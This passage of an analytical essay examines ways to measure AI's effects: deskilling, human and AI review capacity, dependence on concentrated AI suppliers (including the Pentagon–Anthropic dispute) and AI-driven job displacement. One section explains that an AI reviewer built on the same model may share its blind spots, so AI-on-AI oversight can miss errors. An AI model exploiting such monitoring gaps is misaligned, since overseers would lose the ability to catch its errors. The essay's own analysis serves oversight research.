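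A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but this difference almost disappeared when the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination.

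The two results conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The studies also counted different growths, and most of the Norwegian doctors had done only about a hundred colonoscopies each with AI. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, but nobody knows its size, so it makes sense to measure it. The insurer could have its checkers assess some claims every quarter without seeing the AI's estimate, and compare their accuracy with earlier years.

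### Whether AI reviewers count

Laboratories already use AI to check AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, saying that staff have no real choice but to have another copy of the company's Astra model read the first one's output. If reviews by AI count towards capacity, a company can buy as much capacity as it likes, and the workload formula no longer limits anything.

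Excluding AI reviews entirely from a measure of oversight capacity would be wasteful, because they may catch errors that a tired person misses. How much they add depends on whether the AI and the person miss the same errors. Suppose a human checker misses 25 percent of errors and an AI reviewer misses 20 percent. If their misses are independent, only 5 percent of errors get past both. If the checker also misses every error the AI misses, 20 percent get past both, which is only slightly better than the 25 percent the checker misses alone. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the AI it checks may share its blind spots, and the checker may be less careful if she knows that software has already reviewed the work.

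Bodkin and colleagues hold that AI review cannot substitute for human understanding until someone makes a strong case that it is safe. That seems right for decisions about building more powerful AI, because AI reviewers could miss an error that every model shares, and the next model could inherit it. This standard is too strict for roof claims, where an auditor can run the seeded-error test on checkers with and without the AI reviewer and credit the firm with the difference. The auditor should still report human hours separately, since an AI reviewer doesn't preserve people's skill or influence.

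### Which measure to require

| Measure | Can someone measure it? | How to game it | Fit with unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reviewers | Easily, from personnel records | Give them other duties | Poor |
| Share of cases reviewed | Easily, from logs | Click, or bundle cases together | Poor |
| Time per case | Fairly easily | Leave files open | Moderate, since attention can wander |
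| Planted errors caught | With effort, for one class of decision | Warn reviewers, or plant easy errors | Good, if planted errors resemble real ones |
| Understanding shown in an audit | Only for a small sample, and untried | Cram, or send the one person who knows | Probably good for complex work, unproven |

For routine decisions, the best choice is to set a minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch and a maximum number of AI decisions per reviewer. An outside auditor should plant the errors, because the firm has a strong incentive to make them easy to catch. Comprehension audits are too expensive for roof claims but suit a laboratory, where a few pieces of work matter a great deal.

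The employer can act on these numbers immediately by hiring, giving reviewers more time or letting AI decide less. A limit on decisions per reviewer also caps delegation, and that cap rises only when supervision increases. With four reviewers checking every claim in full, the insurer could let AI settle 300 claims a week. This limit is easier to justify than a cap of 40 percent because the board can derive it from how long a review takes and how many errors it is willing to miss.

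Measures of oversight are most useful when the concern is unnoticed errors. They are also useful when the concern is lost skill, if reviewers take some of the tests without AI. They are less useful for tracking people's collective influence, because a reviewer who catches every wrong payment may still have no say over which claims AI settles or the rules for paying them.

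## Measuring dependence on a single provider

When an insurer's AI supplier has an outage, the insurer can't settle claims that day, even if its checkers catch every planted error. One can estimate a whole industry's exposure by measuring how concentrated its business is among a few suppliers.

Competition authorities usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each supplier's market share in percent and add up the squares. The result is close to 0 when many tiny suppliers share the market, and 10,000 when one supplier has all of it. Suppose five suppliers provide the AI that settles house claims in a country, with shares of 40, 30, 20, 5 and 5 percent. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 25 + 25 = 2,950. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two claims picked at random went through the same supplier, here 29.5 percent. The American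 merger guidelines of 2023 treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Then an auditor discovers that the second supplier only resells the first one's model under another name. Their shares now count as a single 70 percent share, and the index becomes 4,900 + 400 + 25 + 25 = 5,350. No customer has changed supplier, but two randomly chosen claims have a 53.5 percent chance of depending on the same model.

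### Four layers

An AI service has at least four layers. Chips do the calculations, a cloud company rents out computers that contain them, a developer trains a model and runs it on those computers, and a software company builds an application around the model. The insurer usually has a contract only with the software company, which has one with the developer, and so on down the chain, so each company may know only its own supplier.

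The index can differ at each layer. In the table, the first three of the five suppliers use the same cloud, the last two share another, and both clouds buy from one chipmaker.

| Layer | How use divides, in percent | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 40, 30, 20, 5, 5 | 2,950 |
| Model | 70, 20, 5, 5 | 5,350 |
| Cloud | 90, 10 | 8,200 |
| Chips | 100 | 10,000 |

The layers fail in different ways, so averaging these measures or regulating only the highest would be a mistake. A cloud outage can stop everything that runs on that cloud within minutes, whereas if a chipmaker stops deliveries, installed chips keep working and the shortage builds up over months. A model can also get worse without stopping. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a workshop's concern that firms have limited visibility over how a model is designed, how its performance changes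 and when its developer will update it.

### What financial regulators can see

Officials know more about this dependence in finance than in any other industry. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For important functions, the register must also list the main subcontractors, so it can show when a supplier is reselling another company's service. European supervisors use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical, and then oversee those suppliers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

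Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties" but took longer to use it. In April 2026 a committee of MPs criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under it by the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In July the Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on November 17, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

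None of the nine designated companies mainly develops AI models. Google and Microsoft do develop them, but regulators oversee only the specific services that the financial system relies on. This gap in oversight is smaller where banks rent their models through a designated cloud provider. But the developer still decides when to retire a model or change how it behaves, and a resilient cloud doesn't protect a bank from those decisions.

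The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority also survey firms about their use of AI. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39 percent of all AI systems in the 2026 survey, up from 33 percent in 2024, and 53 percent of the systems that firms rated most important, up from 35 percent. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) puts the three largest cloud and computing suppliers' share of the reported relationships at 79 percent. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three had 73 percent for cloud and 44 percent for models. The regulators warn that different firms answered in different years, so the increases are only a rough guide to the trend.

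Such figures aren't enough to calculate the index. If three suppliers hold 79 percent between them, the index could be about 2,100 if the three are equal and the rest are tiny, or more than 6,000 if one of the three holds nearly all of that share. A relationship also counts the same whether a bank is trying out a chatbot or running its fraud checks on the supplier's system. Figures for models can also overlap. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76 percent of the financial firms surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57 percent used Google's and 35 percent used Anthropic's. These add up to 168 percent because many firms use several, and the survey doesn't show which of them a firm could do without.

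Firms may not know the answers. Only 24 percent of respondents to the British survey reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, compared with 77 percent for those they build. To manage this, 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. An insurer, for example, can't report whose model its software uses if the software company doesn't tell it.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created to watch for risks that cross borders, came to similar conclusions in an October 2025 report on monitoring AI. The FSB (2025) described such monitoring as still at an early stage and named three things to look at in a supplier: how critical it is, how concentrated the market is and how easily customers could substitute another. It found that dependence on suppliers was among the hardest vulnerabilities to monitor, because data are scarce and the systems are opaque.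 According to PYMNTS's *FSB and BIS Warn Financial Authorities About Potential Risks of AI*, the FSB also warns that generative AI comes from a small number of suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud infrastructure and trained models.

The warnings had become more urgent by late 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026) concludes that advances in AI are deepening the connections between financial firms through common technologies and providers. European Central Bank research from the same month found that shared AI could expose institutions to the same risks even when they use it for different tasks, and called for better data and stronger oversight of critical suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The FSB has issued 12 "sound practices" for firms to consider when they adopt AI, according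 to Hodge's *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'* (2026), but neither these practices nor the two warnings amount to a limit on concentration.

### Why separate suppliers can fail together

Farmers who all plant one variety of potato can lose the whole crop to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan borrowed the farming term "monoculture" to describe firms that all use the same algorithm. They proved that these firms can end up worse off even without a shared failure, although the algorithm is more accurate than what they used before and each firm is right to adopt it.

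Their model concerns firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. In a simplified version with invented figures, two firms each hire one of three candidates, one excellent and two adequate, and chance decides which firm picks first. A human interviewer mistakenly ranks the excellent candidate last 20 percent of the time, and a hiring algorithm does so 8 percent of the time. Two interviewers make their mistakes independently, but two copies of the algorithm always produce the same ranking.

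| | Firm A hires her | Firm B hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use interviewers | 48% | 48% | 96% |
| Only firm A uses the algorithm | 55% | 43% | 98% |
| Both use the algorithm | 46% | 46% | 92% |

If firm B uses an interviewer, firm A does better with the algorithm (55 percent) than with an interviewer (48 percent). If firm B uses the algorithm, firm A still does better with the algorithm (46 percent) than with an interviewer (43 percent). The same is true for firm B, so both adopt the algorithm and end up with 46 percent instead of the 48 they started with. When one firm's interviewer overlooks the candidate, the other firm's may notice her, but when both firms use the same ranking, they both overlook her. The Ithaca railway case has the same structure. The firms' loss depends on the algorithm's error rate, and both would be better off with an algorithm that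 overlooked her only 3 percent of the time.

Buying from different suppliers would solve the problem if their models made different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a question with four choices would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

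Goel and colleagues similarly found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities grew. Later that year, *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang and colleagues showed that different companies' models often gave very similar responses even to open-ended requests with no correct answer. All three studies used models that are now old, and none tested insurance claims, so the size of the overlap in any particular office is unknown.

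Even a moderate overlap between suppliers' errors makes the index much less informative. Suppose that any other supplier's model would also get wrong half of the claims that one supplier's model gets wrong. At an index of 2,950, two of the country's insurers picked at random, in proportion to how much AI they use, have a 29.5 percent chance of having the same supplier and sharing every error. In the other 70.5 percent of cases, they have different suppliers and share half. A claim that one insurer's AI gets wrong therefore has about a 65 percent chance of going wrong at the other. Dividing the market among a thousand equal suppliers would reduce the index to 10, but this chance would only fall to about 50 percent.

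A regulator can measure the overlap by running the same few thousand old claims through every supplier's AI and counting the errors the models share. This count matters more than the correlation. Models that get 10 percent of claims wrong and share 40 percent of those errors have 40 shared errors per 1,000 claims. Models that get 4 percent wrong and share 60 percent of those errors have only 24, although their errors are more strongly correlated.

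### How long it would take to leave

The index measures only one of the FSB's three concerns, concentration. It does not measure whether customers can switch to another supplier, which is more useful for an individual firm to know.

Two insurers each buy all their AI from one supplier, so each has a concentration index of 10,000. At each insurer, AI settles 400 claims a week, and staff could settle 150 of those by hand. One insurer has already tried a second supplier's model on its own claims and can switch in a week. The other would need six weeks to find a supplier, negotiate, rewrite the instructions it gives the AI and test the results. If both lose their supplier, each backlog grows by 250 claims a week until the insurer has switched, reaching 250 claims at the first and 1,500 at the second.

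Three figures describe dependence on a single provider: the time it takes to switch, the cost of switching, and the share of the work that people can do without AI. A manager's estimates are likely to be optimistic, so the insurer should test them with a drill. The insurer would cut off the AI without notice in an ordinary week, have staff work on real claims, and record how many they settle and how many errors they make. The drill has to last long enough for a backlog to form, because in a one-day drill staff can put off difficult claims until the next day. The drill also tests whether staff still have the skill to do the work.

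Financial rules already contain much of this. The European act requires firms to plan how they would leave a supplier that supports an important function, and to test their continuity plans at least once a year. British banks and insurers must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the longest disruption that customers or the financial system could bear, and show that they could stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. A regulator could name the sudden loss of an AI supplier as one of those scenarios.

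A hundred insurers could each pass this drill and still all fail at once if they rely on the same backup supplier. In the market with shares of 40, 30, 20, 5 and 5 percent, suppose that the largest supplier fails and all its customers have chosen the second largest as their backup. The second supplier's load jumps from 30 percent of the market to 70, or 2.3 times its previous load, and it may not have enough computers to handle that. Only someone who can see every firm's backup plan can discover that the firms have chosen the same backup. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, asked firms and suppliers in August 2026 to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

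### The Pentagon and Claude

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each company had a quarter of the maximum contract value, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,500. But for a time Claude was the only leading model available on the department's classified networks, so the index for that work was 10,000.

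The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. The talks failed, and in late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and gave those that relied on them most, including the Pentagon, up to six months to switch. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the classified networks. The restrictions also cover defence contractors' work for the Pentagon (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

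The six-month deadline is weak evidence of how long a replacement takes. To measure that, the department would have to record for each system when the new model first did the work as well as Claude had. But the contrast between hours and months does show that a signed contract with a second supplier is a poor guide to how long it takes to move the work.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough grounds to conclude that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a risk to national security. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's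 Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. The ruling still stood in late November.

In this case, a customer lost access to the supplier's system through a political and legal dispute, and some contractors lost access through a dispute they were not party to, even though the system never went down. A drill that simulates only a data centre failure would miss this risk. A backup plan that relied on a second company reselling Claude would miss it too, since a ban on the model would remove both sources.

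The case also gives a reason to doubt that less dependence is always better. A customer who can leave in a week has little to fear from a supplier's demands, including limits on use. That will please people who think a private company should not restrict a government's lawful actions, but not those who saw Anthropic's conditions as a safeguard.

### Choosing between the index and the drill

The index is simple to calculate, but good data for it is hard to get, at least at the model layer. Registers that record which model each application uses would fill most of this gap. Drills produce better evidence, but each one covers only a single firm and takes up working days.

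Both can be gamed. An insurer can sign a standby contract that it never tests, or send a token amount of work to a second supplier. This would satisfy a rule that only required two suppliers, but it barely changes the index. Moving 1 percent of claims lowers the insurer's own figure from 10,000 to 9,802. Resale is the more serious loophole. As with planted errors, an outsider should run the drills, so that the manager cannot choose a quiet week.

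The index is a moderately good proxy for common failure and for a supplier's leverage if it covers the right layer, and a better one alongside a count of shared errors. Limiting it has a drawback, though, because spreading work across more suppliers makes small failures more common, even as it makes a total failure rarer. For example, if each supplier holding customer data has a 1 percent chance of a serious leak each year, an insurer with five suppliers has almost a 5 percent chance of at least one leak a year.

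An insurer also can't do much about the concentration of its market, but it can prepare to leave its own supplier, so it makes sense to give the two quantities to different bodies. A financial regulator could base a review trigger on the index for models, and a firm's board could set a minimum share of claims that the firm must be able to settle within, say, five days of losing its AI supplier.

Neither number would be much help to the director who fears the loss of collective influence. If a hundred unrelated suppliers each had 1 percent of the market, the index would be only 100, but their AI could still settle every claim in the country and write the rules for paying them. An insurer that can switch suppliers in an afternoon may only be replacing one AI with another. The drill without any AI is more relevant because it tests whether people could still take the work back, an ability RAND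 counts among the conditions for recovering control. But that ability gives people no say over the work while AI is doing it.

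## Counting employment displaced

An insurer can take work back from AI only if it still employs people who can do it. Those people also lose income if AI displaces them, which is the harm that a count of lost jobs addresses most directly. Measuring displacement requires estimating how much paid work people would have had without AI, which personnel records don't show.

The number of jobs AI displaced at the insurance office depends on how many people the office would have needed without AI, but the staff list shows only that it shrank from twelve people to five. If its workload stayed the same, AI displaced seven jobs. If storms raised the number of claims by a quarter in the meantime, the office would have needed fifteen people without AI, so AI displaced ten. If the firm lost customers and would have needed only nine people, AI displaced four.

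One company's use of AI may displace workers at another. Suppose AI lets the insurer lower its prices, and it wins customers from a rival that uses no AI. The rival dismisses three assessors and truthfully gives lost business as the reason. Lower prices might also persuade more people to insure their houses, which would create work. A count taken inside one firm misses both effects.

### What a count of layoffs misses

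Governments tend to start with layoffs because employers already have to report large ones. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 full-time staff to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. A layoff of 50 to 499 people counts only if it affects at least 33 percent of the full-time staff at a site, so a factory with 300 workers can lay off 90 of them without notice. California and New York have their own versions of the law.

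The manager of the insurance office never laid anyone off. He did not replace people who left, so a count of layoffs would show no displacement. It would also miss the trainees the firm would have hired for a new branch it never opened. If he had instead cut twelve people from 40 hours a week to 20, half their paid work would have gone without a dismissal. If he had stopped using outside assessors, the count would have left them out because they were contractors. Burns, a lawyer who advises employers, similarly argues in *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?* (2026) that attrition and reduced hiring may add up to significant displacement without triggering a notice.

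### None in New York, 142,393 nationwide

Two American counts of layoffs caused by AI differ widely. In March 2025, New York's labor department began asking employers who file layoff notices whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed. Over the next year more than 160 companies filed notices, and none said yes, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find work, counts the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, it counted 692,510 announced cuts, and employers cited AI for 142,393 of them, about 21 percent, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

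| | New York's form | The Challenger count |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Large layoffs and closures in one state | Job cuts announced anywhere in the United States |
| Who hears the reason | The state labor department | Often investors, staff and the press |
| How AI comes up | A box to tick, then the name of the technology | The employer mentions it |
| Result | 0 of more than 160 companies | 142,393 of 692,510 job cuts |

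Part of the difference is scope. The New York figure covers roughly the year to spring 2026, and fewer than 5 percent of the cuts in the 2025 Challenger count were attributed to AI. Even so, if AI had contributed to 5 percent of New York's notices and every company had answered honestly, the chance that all 160 would leave the box blank would be about 1 in 3,700. If AI had contributed to 1 percent, the chance would be about 20 percent. The zero is therefore believable if AI rarely caused mass layoffs in the state, but suspicious if it did so nearly as often as the announcements implied. The comparison is loose, since Challenger counts jobs and a few large technology companies may account for many of them.

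Employers also have reasons to leave the box on the form blank. New York never amended its statute to mention the question, so employers may doubt that they have to answer it, or think it covers only layoffs caused by AI alone. They gain nothing by ticking the box. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer interviewed in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), expects that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

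Investors are more receptive to layoffs attributed to AI. When Jack Dorsey cut about 40 percent of the staff of his payments company, Block, he wrote that the business was strong and that AI allowed smaller teams. A chief executive who had hired too many people would have reason to give this explanation instead of admitting the mistake. In a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by the website Resume.org, 59 percent said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), a California legislative analysis, cites this survey as well as reports that Oracle cut staff to pay for its AI data centres and that Meta planned to do the same. Those jobs might have existed without AI, even though AI isn't doing the work.

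The Challenger count can also rise faster than displacement can. Employers blamed AI for 1,265 cuts in October 2026 and 20,992 in November, though nothing about the technology changed sixteenfold in a month. In November, Ohio-based Procter & Gamble announced that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Ohio's announced cuts rose to 15,790 that month, from 1,380 a year earlier (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). One plan that will take four years to carry out may therefore account for much of November's jump.

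The 21 percent is even less reliable than the number of cuts, because it also depends on how many jobs employers cut for other reasons. From January to November 2025, employers announced 1,170,821 cuts and blamed AI for 54,694 of them, or 4.7 percent. Cuts for other reasons then fell by half, partly because government cuts fell by 92 percent. If the number of AI cuts had stayed the same, AI's share would still have risen to 9 percent.

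Announced cuts are also a small part of all layoffs. American employers laid off or discharged roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that rate, 142,393 cuts in eleven months would be less than 1 percent of the total. Gallup found a similar share when it surveyed workers. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports that only 1 percent of those who had been laid off named AI as the main reason. Workers may not know why they were laid off, and Gallup warned that its figure could miss restructuring that AI made possible.

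### What California's law counts

The drafts of California's Senate Bill 951 show that changing a few words can matter a great deal. The law firm Ogletree summarised the April 2026 version, and GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces the text that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30.

| Version | AI's part in the job losses | Smallest number covered | Notice | If hiring stops because of AI |
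|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | "In whole or primarily" | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 90 days | Employer notifies the state |
| June | "In whole" | 50 workers laid off in 30 days | 60 days | Employer notifies the state |
| Enacted | "In whole or in substantial part" | 50 employees laid off in 30 days, at a site with at least 75 | 60 days | State studies the subject by 2028 |

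Suppose there are three layoffs of 100 people each, and AI is the only reason for one, half the reason for another and a tenth of the reason for the third. Under a law that counts layoffs caused "in whole" by AI, the total would be 100 displaced workers. It would probably be 200 if the wording were "in substantial part", and 300 if it were "in part". Counting each layoff in proportion to AI's role would give 160, but no employer could work out those proportions.

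The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, opposed the June draft partly because it relied on "a fact that is nearly impossible to establish". The committee agreed that AI would probably never be the only cause of a layoff, so it broadened the wording to "in substantial part". The enacted law doesn't define "substantial".

In other respects the bill became narrower. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), which collects the official summaries of each draft, shows that the threshold of 25 workers remained after one round of amendments but was later removed. The June version still covered public employers and long-term contractors, and gave displaced workers at larger employers a right to bid first for other jobs there. None of this is in the final text. It mainly requires employers to state, in notices they already had to give, how many layoffs are substantially due to AI or other automation,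 what those workers did, and what type of system will do it instead. The state must publish summaries every quarter.

The April draft might have required an employer of twelve to give notice if it eliminated three posts because of AI, but the enacted law doesn't. A company with thousands of staff can also dismiss 45 people in March and 45 more in May without reporting anything. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the penalties are also unchanged, and the new provisions set none specifically for an employer who blames weak demand for a layoff that AI caused. The text contains no start date. California laws usually take effect on the following January 1, although Giella gives July 2027.

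### Asking for more than layoffs

Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers' layoff notices to address AI and other technological change. A bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026, but neither has become law.

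New York's legislature has gone furthest, passing the AI Labor Information Act in June 2026. The act would apply to publicly traded companies and to businesses with more than 50 employees. Its text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), calls for yearly estimates of how many employees were displaced or had their hours cut because of AI, how many were hired or given more hours because of it, and how many previously filled posts the company left empty because of it. These estimates would include the office that shrank from twelve to five, but not contractors or posts that never existed. The text also doesn't specify whether a national company should count only its staff in New York.

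On August 27, Senator Michelle Hinchey, who sponsored the bill, and her allies were still asking Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). In late November, Smith Moses' *Businesses Must Report AI Hiring*, an automated bill tracker, showed no action by Hochul, who has until the end of the year to act.

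Critics doubt that companies can tell how many jobs AI has displaced. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them outright, so each company would draw the line differently. He's right that the line is hard to draw. If AI lets ten assessors do the work of twelve and two leave, the manager has to guess whether he would have replaced them without AI. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, fears that adding up such guesses could mislead lawmakers. The reports could still be useful for seeing where employers think their hiring is changing, as long as nobody treats the total as a measurement.

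Another bill pending in New York avoids part of the problem by counting hours. It would require notice when an employer with at least 50 full-time staff eliminates positions because of AI, or cuts total working hours by at least 25 percent within twelve months. A firm that moved everyone from 40 hours a week to 30 would have to give notice even if it dismissed nobody. The employer would still have to decide whether AI was a substantial cause.

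### Comparing workers instead of asking employers

Economists try to estimate what employment would have been without AI from data on people whom AI should have affected less. National figures are too coarse for this because they don't separate AI from everything else that affects hiring. For example, Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that American employment fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected it to rise by 90,000, yet the unemployment rate also fell, to 4 percent.

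*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as programming and customer service, with less exposed ones. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison is between people at the same firm in the same month, so a bad year at one company can't explain the result. A shock to one occupation across all firms could still explain it, such as rising interest rates that made software companies hire fewer programmers, although the pattern persisted when technology firms and computer jobs were left out.

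*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had almost no effect on Danish workers' earnings or hours. The study surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. It compared adopters with non-adopters, before and after the tools arrived, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 1 percent.

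The two findings can both be true. The Danish study's main comparison follows people who already had jobs, so it is poorly suited to detecting a fall in the hiring of trainees. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger looked for such a fall in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using American résumés and job postings covering 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mostly because of reduced hiring rather than more dismissals. Early adopters may differ from other firms in other ways, but if this result is right, the layoff laws miss most of the decline.

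A relative decline also doesn't measure how many jobs were lost overall. Suppose programming and nursing each employ 100 people, and AI leads employers to create five fewer programming jobs and five more nursing jobs. Programming employment is then nearly 10 percent below nursing employment, but total employment is still 200. To estimate total job losses from that gap, an economist has to assume how much AI affected the comparison group, here nursing, because the data can't be used to measure it.

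All three studies also predate most of 2026's AI systems. In October 2026, Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data company Lightcast, said her firm was not seeing workers replaced "en masse" in the data (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). This evidence makes it plausible that young people have fewer openings in exposed occupations, but it does not yet show mass replacement.

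### Labour's share of income

Another approach is to measure the share of a country's income that goes to its workers, without identifying the cause of each lost job. One common version divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, all the income that production in the country generates.

A fall in employees' share of gross income is weak evidence of displacement. In the United States, the share had fallen several percentage points from its level around 1970 before generative AI existed. It can also fall when other kinds of income grow. If workers receive $52 of every $100 and chipmakers then earn an extra $4 in profit, the workers' share drops from 52 to 50 percent, although no worker has lost a job or any pay. Gross income includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, so a boom in short-lived computers lowers the share. The share falls too when a company turns an employee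 into a self-employed contractor for the same money, because her earnings no longer count as employee pay.

Some people want to watch labour's share of income for a different reason. If institutions treat people well partly because they need their work, that share is a rough sign of how much people are needed. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* takes up this argument using a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. The model ranks tasks by complexity, and AI automates the simplest first. If task complexity has no limit, some tasks always remain for people, and labour can keep its share at least for a while. If there is a limit, AI eventually reaches it and labour's share collapses.

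Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner point out that a new kind of job may only recombine old skills, so new jobs may support the hopeful version less than they seem to. Writing prompts for an AI, for example, combines deciding what one wants, reading the result and judging it. Nottingham hoped that people could stay ahead by becoming more capable, but then conceded Trammell's further point that companies have a large incentive to automate work as long as wages are a large cost. A share that is healthy today may therefore not stay that way.

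The share also doesn't show who earns the wages. If an insurer replaces 100 assessors earning $60,000 each with two engineers earning $3 million each, it still pays $6 million in wages, and the share doesn't change. It is therefore a moderate proxy for collective influence at best. Its one advantage is that statisticians calculate it from national accounts, and no single company can do much to change it.

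### What a cap would prohibit

Suppose a law allowed AI to displace no more than 2 percent of insurance jobs a year. When an assessor resigns, her manager needs to know whether he may leave the post empty. That depends on what his company and every other insurer would have done without AI, which nobody can know.

The legislature could replace a cap on jobs displaced by AI with a rule that firms can follow, such as a ban on cutting staff by more than 2 percent a year. The ban would also stop a firm that had never used AI from making larger cuts when it lost customers. It would not restrict a new insurer that opened with five employees and used AI for the rest of the work, because that insurer would have cut nobody. If customers moved to the cheaper newcomer, the older firms could fail and their staff would lose their jobs anyway.

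A government could forbid AI to do certain jobs. Korinek and Suh consider a society that reserves some jobs for people, such as judge and priest, and find that enough reserved jobs can keep wages growing even when AI could do everything. They also find that slowing automation can benefit workers but gives up a growing fraction of output. Nottingham objects to giving up growth to protect people who already have the jobs. A better reason to reserve the job of judge is that a judge's decisions carry authority. But that is a reason to limit the delegation of those decisions, which counting jobs does only indirectly. For example, a law that made insurers employ people to sit beside the AI would preserve wages without giving those people any influence over decisions.

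Displacement is therefore hard to measure, because it requires an estimate of what employment would have been without AI, and easy to game, because an employer can choose which reason to give for cutting jobs. It tracks lost income well but incompletely, since people can keep their jobs on lower pay. It is a poor guide to unnoticed errors or dependence on a supplier, and only a rough guide to lost skill.

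Another way to address lost income, without requiring anyone to stop using AI, is to pay the people who lose it. Hinchey's original bill taxed companies that replaced workers with AI, but she dropped the tax because she had no clear answer about where the money would go. The tax would also have required the same impossible count of displaced workers as a cap. Supporting people who have lost their wages doesn't require that count, because they need money whatever the cause.

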